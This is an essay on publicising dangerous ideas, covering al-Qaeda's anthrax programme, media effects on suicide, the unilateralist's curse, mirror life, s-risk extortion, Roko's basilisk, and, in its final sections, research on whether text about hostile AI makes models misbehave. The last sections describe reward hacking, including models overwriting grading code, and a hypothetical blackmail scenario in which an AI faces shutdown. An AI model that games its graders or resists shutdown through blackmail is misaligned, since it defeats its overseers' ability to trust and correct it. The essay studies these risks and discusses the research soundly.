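The most frequently cited case comes from a message on one of two computers that Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller claimed they were loot from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent the message to Atif on 15 April 1999, and *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reproduces part of it.

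Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons. He wrote that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He added that the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The next month he and Atif started a weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that this enemy may have been William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of him with the bag later allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

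Zawahiri's message is about as direct as evidence of an attention hazard gets. He was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to give his enemies credit. But the message records where he believed the idea came from, and people are often wrong about that. Al-Qaeda might have thought of biological weapons even if American officials had kept quiet.

Al-Qaeda would probably have sought weapons of mass destruction even without Cohen's warnings. Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty, and al-Qaeda's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee for them. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work on such weapons to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced its interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack was reported worldwide,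 so al-Qaeda could have learned of it without any official warnings. This evidence does not rule out Cohen's influence, but the warnings probably affected which weapon al-Qaeda tried first more than whether it wanted one.

The programme also failed. The scientist whom Zawahiri and Atif recruited could not obtain what he needed, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the invasion drove him out of his laboratory in 2001. Pita and Gunaratna note that even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams of specialists, had lines of research that failed. The most tempting part of the warnings, the claim that such weapons were simple to make, was therefore badly misleading. The exaggeration may have led al-Qaeda to waste some effort, but the next group could be more competent.

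### Suicide in the news

We can't judge from one message how often publicity leads to harm. Suicide is the best-measured case because it is, sadly, common enough for researchers to compare the number of deaths before and after a news story. They call the imitation of publicised suicides the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, whose suicide reportedly led some young men to take their own lives.

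*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020) pooled studies that counted suicides before and after non-fictional media reports, over periods of up to two months. It found 31 usable studies and based its main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias. It measured the rate ratio, which is the suicide rate after the reports divided by the rate otherwise expected.

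After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports included the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). For reporting on suicide in general, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise, but the interval, from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise, includes zero.

That last result is less reassuring than it looks because it is a figure per article. Ten extra articles would imply a rise of about 2%, or about 8% at the upper end of the interval. The result also rests on only five studies, which typically followed events for a single day, and it combines sensational stories with sober ones and some that may have helped.

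None of these studies was an experiment, so Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues could not test whether the reports caused the deaths. Studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished, and adding the weaker studies lowers the estimated rise from 13% to 10%. Still, coincidence is a poor explanation for the pattern. Bad economic news might raise the total number of suicides, but it would be unlikely to shift people towards the method a celebrity had just used. The rise was also larger after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than after those of other celebrities (8%), as one would expect if people imitate those they identify with.

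Some coverage of suicide seems to protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until others talk him out of it. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites various studies which found that stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis can reduce suicides and suicidal thoughts. It also mentions a song by the rapper Logic, named after the telephone number of an American crisis line, which led to a large increase in calls. It gives no combined estimate of the protective effect.

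Their own analysis covered 15 studies of guidelines for journalists, from 11 countries. After the guidelines came out, news items were 33% more likely to leave out the method and 56% more likely to include accurate information about suicide and its prevention. Only three of the studies measured deaths, too few to establish whether the guidelines saved lives. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that both the amount and quality of reporting make a difference.

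The lesson from suicide research, to describe the danger and what people can do about it but leave out the means, probably applies to warnings about catastrophes too. The percentages from that research don't apply. In one American survey, about 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, and a person in that state can act alone. Very few people want to kill millions, and almost all of them lack the ability. The largest effects in the suicide research also followed news of actual deaths, so the closest parallel is coverage of a real attack. A forecast of extinction is more like general reporting on suicide, where the effect per article was too small to detect.

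Researchers also could not repeat these measurements for catastrophes, which are too rare. Suppose that groups attempt mass murder with some type of weapon once a decade on average, and that publicity raises the rate by 13%. The expected number of attempts over a century would rise from 10 to 11.3, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Yet the extra attempt could kill far more people than all the imitative suicides combined.

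### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most experts handle dangerous information carefully, it takes only one of them to release it. Suppose 20 scientists each know of a discovery that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. So the chance that at least one publishes is 64%. In general, for N people who each have a probability p of making the mistake,

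P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five people, the chance that at least one acts is 23%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the object's value. The group goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody in the example is selfish or especially careless.

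The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Scientists who trained together and read the same journals will often make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure. If all 20 always reached the same verdict, the figure would be only 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar decision in 1939, when he realised that uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb. He told nobody until war broke out, then confided in colleagues because he feared Germany would build one first. This helped to start the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated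 the German threat.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good make themselves less likely to do so. They can discuss the matter first, although discussing dangerous information may itself leak it. If they can't talk, each can reason that his decision to publish only makes a difference if everyone else has decided not to publish, which is a sign that he is too optimistic. He should therefore publish only if the benefits look large. The group can also agree to follow a rule, such as a majority vote.

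Even a weak rule requiring agreement makes a mistaken release much less likely. If at least two of the 20 scientists in the example must favour publication, the chance falls from 64% to 26%. Requiring three lowers it to about 8%, and requiring a majority lowers it to less than one in a billion.

The same rule also suppresses information that people ought to have. Suppose publication would do good, but each scientist has only a 30% chance of seeing this. If anyone may publish, someone almost certainly will, whereas under majority rule the chance of publication is about 2%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so the rule would seem to have required him to keep quiet.

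Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following the principle in the past would have done any good, since dissidents and mavericks have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggest that scholars in the past were too deferential for other reasons, which the curse helped to offset, whereas scientists today win prizes for being first.

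Neither side has counted the cases, but wrongly publishing something is harder to undo than wrongly keeping it secret. A member of the group can still publish a secret later, but nobody can withdraw the design of a weapon once it is out. That makes the principle more persuasive for weapons than for leaks like Ellsberg's, where the people keeping the secret also had an interest in avoiding embarrassment. The result also depends on who gets a vote, and Bostrom and colleagues note that a wider electorate, including people affected by the decision, might well have backed Ellsberg.

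### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicised a danger that hardly anyone outside their fields had heard of. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one version of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has created, would be made entirely of the opposite versions. Their paper in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argued that immune systems and natural predators might largely fail to deal with such an organism. The scientists could not rule out that it would spread around the world and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

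The scientists who warned about mirror organisms had several reasons for going public. Some researchers had already begun early work towards making such organisms, out of curiosity and for possible uses in medicine, so keeping quiet would not have stopped it. Making one was probably at least a decade away and would need a lot of money, so funders could still easily prevent it. The benefits also looked small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror organism. Some of those who gave the warning had hoped to create one, and most had been sceptical of the danger at first.

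*Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay on the article, adds that the threat is avoidable only if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others do too. A funder who had learned of the danger in confidence could turn down a grant application but could not explain why, and the applicant would try elsewhere.

Critics could object that the article created the worst kind of attention hazard, because it told anyone who wants to end the world where to look. The authors also released a long technical report. Their best defence is that nobody could act on the idea for years, which leaves time to make it harder to carry out. They recommended that funders refuse to support efforts to create mirror bacteria, and that governments consider controls on some of the steps towards them. But the idea will still be in print when the technology improves. In a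 later article for Think Global Health, some of the scientists acknowledged that once mirror bacteria became feasible, it would be hard to stop a determined person from making something terrible.

Alarm about an uncertain danger could also hold back useful research. Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and invited other experts to find fault with it. They proposed no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules or most research into synthetic cells. It is hard to say whether this research would escape new restrictions if the public panicked.

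The article did start the discussion its authors wanted. They planned follow-up meetings for 2025, and researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. The Think Global Health article welcomed this as a rare case of global cooperation, but argued that scientists' self-restraint was not enough and that governments needed to turn it into lasting policy. The statement is evidence that the warning reached the people who could act on it. Nobody had expected mirror bacteria before the mid-2030s, so their absence in 2026 is not evidence that the warning worked.

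American microbiologists set a precedent for being open about a danger and still acting together. In 1974 they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

### What defenders gain from openness

The general argument for openness is that people can't defend themselves against something they have never heard of. Bostrom himself thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are frequently greater. He also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets brings officials status and power. Those officials therefore have a motive to exaggerate the harm publication would do.

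Attempts at secrecy can also attract the attention they were meant to avoid. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired British intelligence officer, the book became a bestseller, though Bostrom calls it rather dull. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment, also owes much of its fame to its removal from an internet forum. An enemy who notices that experts have suddenly stopped discussing a subject may conclude that it is worth investigating.

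Whether a warning does more good than harm depends largely on how likely people who would misuse the idea were to think of it anyway. In an invented example, a warning makes it 90% likely that a hostile group will try a certain weapon, but the defences it prompts cut the group's chance of success from 10% to 5%. The risk after the warning is then 4.5%. If the group had a 60% chance of thinking of the weapon itself, the risk without the warning would have been 6%, so the warning helped. If that chance was only 20%, the risk would have been 2%, and the warning more than doubled it. With these numbers, the warning reduces the risk only if the group's chance of thinking of the weapon itself was above 45%.

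By that reasoning, officials in 1997 had little reason to keep quiet about the existence of biological weapons, which was already widely known after decades of American and Soviet military programmes. The case for telling the world that such weapons were easy to make was much weaker. Mirror life is a harder case. Few terrorists would have thought of it on their own, but a warning could also do more good, because the researchers most likely to create mirror life did not want to hurt anyone and could decide to stop.

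## Whether to publicise scenarios of extreme suffering

The scientists who warned about mirror life could assume that almost every reader would want to prevent it. People who work on s-risks can't be so confident. Some of the outcomes they study would result from someone wanting or threatening to cause suffering. And a reader who becomes convinced that the future may hold vast suffering could conclude that it would be better for humanity to go extinct.

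An s-risk can exist even in a future that goes well for nearly everyone. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The unhappy beings would make up only about one in ten billion, but they would vastly outnumber all the humans who have ever lived.

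In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes between suffering that is a side effect of a large project, suffering that intelligent beings cause on purpose, and suffering that arises naturally. Publicising the risk of side effects seems least dangerous. For example, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor warned in 2017 that a superintelligent AI might simulate minds in enough detail that they could suffer. Most AI developers would presumably rather avoid that, so telling them about it is unlikely to do harm. The reasons for caution mostly concern deliberate harm and the conclusions that readers might draw.

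### When a threat pays

The Effective Altruism Foundation is a charity whose research arm became the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, threats against altruistic values by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". If so, altruists who publish the outcomes they most want to avoid might show extortionists what to threaten.

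A small game shows when this would matter. Suppose an extortionist threatens to cause terrible suffering unless an altruistic organisation hands over something worth 10. Carrying out the threat would cost the extortionist 5. The invented payoffs are:

| Outcome | Extortionist | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target gives in | +10 | −10 |
| Target refuses, extortionist backs down | 0 | 0 |
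| Target refuses, extortionist carries out the threat | −5 | −100 |

Once the target has refused, the extortionist does better by backing down, so a target that knows this can safely refuse. To be believed, the extortionist needs a way to commit in advance to carrying out the threat, such as a reputation for ruthlessness or, for an AI system, a program that others can inspect. The target then loses 10 by giving in and 100 by refusing, so it gives in and the extortionist gains.

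But the target can commit itself too. If the extortionist knows that the target always refuses, making the threat would cost 5 and gain nothing. The target doesn't even have to refuse every time. If it gives in with probability p, a committed extortionist can expect

10p − 5(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above one third.

The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* quotes similar reasoning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the internet forum LessWrong. In his example, two people can share $10 only if they agree how to divide it. If the other person demands $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding $6.

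Some extortionists may carry out their threats even against a target that refuses to give in, out of spite or because they committed themselves before they learned of its policy. Suppose ten parties are able to make the threat. If they expect the target to give in, all ten threaten it and it loses 100 in total. If it refuses, it loses 100 for each party that carries out the threat anyway. Refusal is better only if fewer than one in ten does so on average. If the threatened harm were 1,000, the limit would be one in a hundred. This is a serious problem for s-risks, where the harm could be enormous. Each side also has a reason to commit itself first, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work the foundation funded, has warned that such a race could end in disaster.

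Publicity matters in this game if the extortionist does not already know what to threaten. Suppose it has to guess, and has a one in five chance of choosing something bad enough to make the target give in. It can expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so the threat is not worth making. If the target has published an essay about its worst fear, the extortionist can expect 10. But if the extortionist knows that the target always refuses, it can expect −5 with or without the essay. Publicising a policy of refusal can also help, because the policy deters only those who have heard of it.

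The same applies to surrogate goals, one of the topics on the foundation's research agenda. An AI system with a surrogate goal would care about preventing something harmless, such as the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size, as much as it cares about preventing suffering. An extortionist would then have reason to threaten to make the sphere, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. But the extortionist has to know about the goal and believe it is real.

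Silence probably wouldn't keep much from an extortionist. *ASI Already Knows About Torture* argues that people worked out how to threaten each other thousands of years ago, and that an AI far more intelligent than humans would think of it immediately. That seems right about the general idea, since it is no secret that compassionate people hate suffering. Silence might still hide how much a particular organisation would concede to prevent suffering. Human extortionists are the most likely to learn something from an essay on these scenarios, but they can't yet cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

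Kidnapping offers some evidence on whether the game describes real extortion. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016) found that concessions to terrorist kidnappers encouraged further kidnappings, as the game predicts. But Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation (2018) found little evidence that the American policy of refusing concessions had deterred kidnappings of Americans. No extortionist is known to have drawn on writing about s-risks.

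### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of a supposedly dangerous idea about suffering also involves a threat. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future AI that wants the best for humanity. The sooner somebody builds it, the more good it can do, so it would prefer people in the past to have given more money to the cause. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income. This policy would give people who foresaw it a reason to donate before the AI existed, but the AI would have less reason to punish people who had never thought of it, because they could not respond to the incentive. Reading the argument would therefore supposedly put the reader in danger, so it became known as the basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

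Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, many later accounts wrongly present it as an appeal for donations.

One objection is that the AI would gain nothing from the punishment. By the time it exists, people have already donated or not, and punishing them would use resources without changing the past. An AI that followed causal decision theory, which Alignment Forum describes as the most popular theory among decision theorists, would choose actions for their effects and so would not punish anyone.

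Roko was relying on rivals to causal decision theory, one of them Yudkowsky's own. Their appeal is clearest in a game against an exact copy of oneself. If both players cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because that pays more whatever the copy does, so both players end up with $1. The rival theories recommend cooperating, because the copy will make the same choice, and both players get $10. Roko thought a donor who could predict the AI's behaviour would be linked to it in a similar way, even though the two lived at different times.

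The link would require the donor to know the AI extremely well. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Someone with only a vague idea of a vengeful AI will be just as frightened whether or not the real one would punish them, so the AI would have no reason to do it. People can also refuse to give in, as in the game above. And there is no particular reason to fear this AI more than one that punishes people for having donated. Nobody has yet given a formal account of how an agent can make itself immune to blackmail, but this open question in decision theory doesn't make Roko's version of the argument work.

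Other users mostly rejected the argument at once. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the site for several years. He said at the time that the post might give a distant superintelligence a motive for blackmail and might give people nightmares, which Roko said had already happened in one case. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version, but worried that somebody might find a variant that worked. He saw no benefit in anyone reading about it, so he thought even a small risk justified deleting it.

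The ban made the idea famous. An anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, inferred from the ban that the forum's members believed the argument. For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the affair, because LessWrong users could not discuss the idea on their own site. In 2014 the online comic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk and *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Yudkowsky has since said that he "very foolishly yelled" at Roko.

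Suppressing ideas may work more often than it seems to. A commenter on *A few misconceptions* pointed out that nobody hears about the cases in which it works, and described a Reddit forum where an automatic filter removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's deletion was conspicuous, and he posted an angry comment with it, partly in capital letters. It is therefore much better evidence against a public ban than against a researcher's quiet decision not to publish.

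The ban also provoked a real threat. *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* recounts that a user called waitingforgodel vowed to increase existential risk by 0.0001% whenever a moderator censored a post. The user would do this by emailing or phoning conservatives in support of a law that would supposedly make a dangerous AI more likely. Yudkowsky deleted a post anyway, and 20 minutes later the user claimed to have carried out the threat. According to the user, Yudkowsky thought the only correct response was to ignore the threat. A commenter calculated that 0.0001% of the world's population was about 6,790 people.

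A few emails almost certainly had no such effect. But the user chose the threat because Yudkowsky had made public how much he cared about existential risk. Yudkowsky refused, and the user carried out the threat anyway, which is the outcome that makes refusing risky. The threat concerned existential risk in general, so people who warn of extinction also reveal what they fear.

### Readers who want others to suffer

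A second fear is that a vivid scenario might appeal to someone cruel or vengeful. Publicity would raise the risk in this way only if that person learned something from the scenario that they would not have thought of themselves, and gained the power to act on it. Zawahiri's message about biological weapons makes the first condition look plausible for technical ideas. It is much less plausible for cruelty, because people have always thought of ways to be cruel without help from futurists. Nobody can meet the second condition yet, since the technology for causing suffering on an astronomical scale doesn't exist, but people could still read an essay published now when it does.

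No known case fits this description. The closest example in the basilisk affair was a milder kind of malice. Alignment Forum compares the spread of the idea to people pranking each other with links to supposedly harmful material.

Researchers who worry about sadistic leaders have mostly focused on keeping such people out of power. Althaus and Tobias Baumann's 2020 report on malevolent actors gives Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that Baumann co-founded, suggests reducing malevolent traits in future people and AI systems, and notes that societies already have laws against extortion. Measures like these would be hard to adopt without telling the public what they were for.

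### Extreme conclusions

The third fear concerns readers who care too much about suffering. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) identify three beliefs that are dangerous in combination. The first is that the future will probably contain more bad than good. The second is that one should always do whatever one calculates to be best, ignoring common-sense morality and other people's views. The third is that one should take ideas literally and act on them in unconventional ways. Someone who held all three might try to cause human extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it.

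Publicity about s-risks mainly encourages the belief that the future will be bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people read an essay and 5% of them come to believe this. If 1% of those 5,000 also reject all ordinary moral restraints, and 20% of those 50 act literally on their beliefs, there are ten dangerous readers. Halving any of the three percentages would halve the total, but the beliefs may well go together, in which case the total would be higher.

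Vollmer and colleagues argue that violence would be wrong on almost any moral view and would also probably increase suffering, because attempts to cause extinction would fail or backfire. They said in 2019 that they knew of no specific instances of wrongful aggression. In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, who objected to bringing people into existence without their consent, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The bombing shows that someone with a related outlook can turn to violence, but it is not evidence that the literature on s-risks causes violence, because his view is much older than that literature.

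Extreme conclusions can also discredit the subject without leading to violence. Peter Hurford, an effective altruist (part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), has argued that promoting several strange ideas at once makes each of them less credible. For example, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* ridicules the basilisk as an "unhinged" belief from the website of Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI. The argument failed, and Yudkowsky neither came up with it nor left it on his website, deleting it in 2010, but critics still use it against him.

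### The guidelines of 2019

In March 2019, Vollmer and colleagues wrote guidelines for people who prioritise reducing suffering, covering everything from scholarly papers to personal blogs and social media. They recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing whether the future will be bad overall. Anyone who does discuss it should include some of the best opposing arguments, going beyond what academics normally expect, and should promote cooperation with people who hold other values. They advise using graphic descriptions of suffering only where essential, because these may prompt rash decisions and distort readers' sense of what is likely. They say riskier material can circulate privately among researchers, and that writers should choose honesty if it conflicts with cooperation.

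The reasons were partly strategic. Vollmer and colleagues hoped that more careful writing would build trust with AI researchers and attract donors and talented staff. They also feared that spreading the three beliefs would reduce trust in their community and damage its reputation, and that the community could not do its work if people came to despise it.

In return, people mainly worried about extinction were to give s-risks more attention. Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asks them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future containing great suffering, and to state assumptions that people focused on suffering might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average. Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Bostrom and several organisations endorsed his recommendations.

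The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who had worked for the foundation's research arm, objected strongly in an essay on effective altruism (Knutsson 2019). He complained that both documents were private and pressed academics to play down pessimistic views. Nick Beckstead worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder that gave the foundation $1 million in July 2019, and was one of two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with a manager at the foundation that the grant might not have gone ahead without the guidelines. He asked Open Philanthropy whether the guidelines were a condition of the grant, and it referred him to its public page about the grant, which didn't answer the question.

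Knutsson also described direct approaches to writers. Stefan Torges, who helped to run the foundation, asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. The paper deals with the objection that a moral theory concerned only with suffering would approve of killing everyone. Knutsson replied that traditional utilitarianism faces a similar objection, since it would approve of killing everyone if happier beings could replace them. Torges did not pursue the matter.

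Knutsson did not prove that the funder bought silence. But in its plans for 2020, the foundation itself said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the grant as an example. It released both sets of guidelines in December 2019, and admitted that it should have published them sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

In a discussion of Knutsson's essay, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Hurford called it "very reasonable" to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. He also criticised Knutsson for not giving the people he accused a chance to reply. A commenter on the foundation's plans complained that the bargain was lopsided, because people who value happiness and suffering equally already had reason to mention s-risks, while people focused on suffering had to present arguments against their own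 moral views. The foundation replied that balanced writing would persuade more people.

There is a good case for asking authors to consider the harm their work might do. York (2020) recommends that philosophers weigh their confidence in an idea against the consequences of publishing it, both if they are right and if they are wrong. But it is harder to defend private pressure from people who also have influence over grants. If pessimists keep quiet, readers can't tell whether experts have considered and rejected pessimism or merely avoid mentioning it. (Vollmer and colleagues thought that most researchers focused on suffering actually expected the future to be very positive.)

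### The case for publicity

Staying silent also has drawbacks, because so few people work on s-risks. In 2016 Althaus and Gloor knew of no organisation except their own that focused mainly on them. They thought this was partly because people avoid thinking about horrible possibilities. It is also easier to recruit people to prevent extinction than to protect strange minds in the distant future, because preventing extinction would protect their own families.

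Working in private had brought limited results by the end of 2019. The foundation had run three research workshops, one of them for 21 AI researchers, and shared nine internal papers with participants, but it had fallen short of its goals for finished written research. It had also not managed to spend $600,000 in its grant fund, partly because it had failed to fill a post.

Baumann discussed s-risks publicly in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), a short book that explains what they are and how to reduce them. It was aimed mainly at effective altruists concerned with the distant future, but the Center for Reducing Suffering offers free electronic and audio versions to anyone. According to Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Baumann argues that preventing s-risks is a sound priority because the risks are not negligible and present actions could raise or lower them. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*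 (2020), Magnus Vinding also argues openly for giving priority to reducing suffering, and urges people who do this to cooperate with those who have other values.

Many measures against s-risks would need support well beyond this group. Baumann's book considers better politics and greater moral concern for other beings, which a few researchers could not achieve alone. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that many moral traditions could support efforts to prevent vast suffering, even if they disagree about whether suffering matters more than happiness. Advocates can make much of this case without graphic scenarios. They also don't need to claim that the future will be bad on the whole, since someone who expects a wonderful future can still support laws against extortion or oppose giving a sadist absolute power.

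## Whether writing about hostile AI makes AI systems hostile

Companies train AI systems on enormous amounts of internet text, including decades of fiction about murderous computers and, more recently, many serious warnings about AI. If a system learns to behave as those texts describe, the warnings will have helped cause what they warned about, even if no human reader did anything wrong.

### From predicting text to acting as an assistant

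A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learns mostly by predicting text. Given a passage, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this over hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens. Many developers end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses a smaller body of text chosen for its higher quality.

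The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives. Given the first half of a recipe, it writes the second half. It makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers fix this in post-training, where they train the model further on sample conversations. They then have it write its own answers and reward the better ones, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

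Post-training uses far less text than pretraining and can't cover every situation an assistant might face. A base model treats "You are an AI assistant" as the opening of a text about AI. In situations post-training didn't cover, the model may continue the way texts about AI usually do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt describes an AI that is about to be shut down, and that the model treats it as a story about a villainous AI with probability v. If villains in the training text resort to blackmail 80% of the time and other AIs 5% of the time, the chance of blackmail is

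0.8v + 0.05(1 − v).

This comes to 27.5% if v is 30%, and 12.5% if v is 10%. More text about hostile AI might raise v, and more text about decent AI might lower it.

Descriptions of how an AI behaves can change what a model trained on them does. This isn't obvious, because people read murder mysteries without killing anyone, and a model might likewise learn that fictional computers rebel without rebelling itself. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that supposedly answered in German. When prompted to act as Pangolin, a model could answer in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

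*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) is the best-known statement of the worry that writing about hostile AI could make AI hostile. TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He argued that training a model to predict essays about why powerful AI will have bad goals may make the model more likely to adopt such goals. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Users of AI safety forums had discussed related ideas since at least 2022, when a pseudonymous writer called Janus described language models as simulators of characters. Turner was mainly proposing experiments, and in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he calls the problem still "pretty hypothetical".

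### Documents about cheating

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The test examined how training on text about "reward hacking" affects a model. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the user wanted.

Researchers had Claude write two sets of synthetic documents. One set claims that Claude often cheats to get a higher reward, and the other claims that it never does. Both sets mention cheating about equally often, and neither includes examples of a model doing it. Any difference between the models trained on each set should therefore come from what the documents claim about Claude, rather than from the topic or from imitating particular tricks.

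Hu and colleagues then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a persuasive phone review, where a model could hide the phone's faults. In the largest model of one series, the rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents saying that Claude cheats, and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% after training on documents saying the opposite. In Haiku, a separate model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell from 4.1% to 2.9% with the second. But one fairly large model did not cheat more after training on the first set, which the researchers could not explain. The smallest model did not cheat less after training on the second, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task.

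The most blatant form of cheating was very rare. In programming puzzles, the models could see the grading code and overwrite it so that any answer passed. After very light post-training, the Haiku model trained on the cheating documents attempted this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model with no added documents. More realistic post-training reduced the rate to roughly zero and left only small traces of the milder cheating.

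This is good evidence that a description can change behaviour, but the effects are small and some of the measurements are loose. For example, one criterion for cheating was whether the model's prose was pretentious. Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nevertheless took the experiment as a warning that publishing descriptions of dangerous AI could make the dangers more likely. That is a lot to conclude from an experiment in which most of the change in the models occurred within about 59 million tokens, equivalent to some 20,000 essays of 3,000 tokens each. The text was all about the habits of one named AI, and the models saw it at the end of pretraining with nothing else mixed in. A single forum post has far less influence, although thousands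 of writers on the same theme might have some. Turner himself did not think pessimists should stop sharing their opinions, and he doubted that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of other tokens.

### Changing the pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text that models saw from the start of training. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining.

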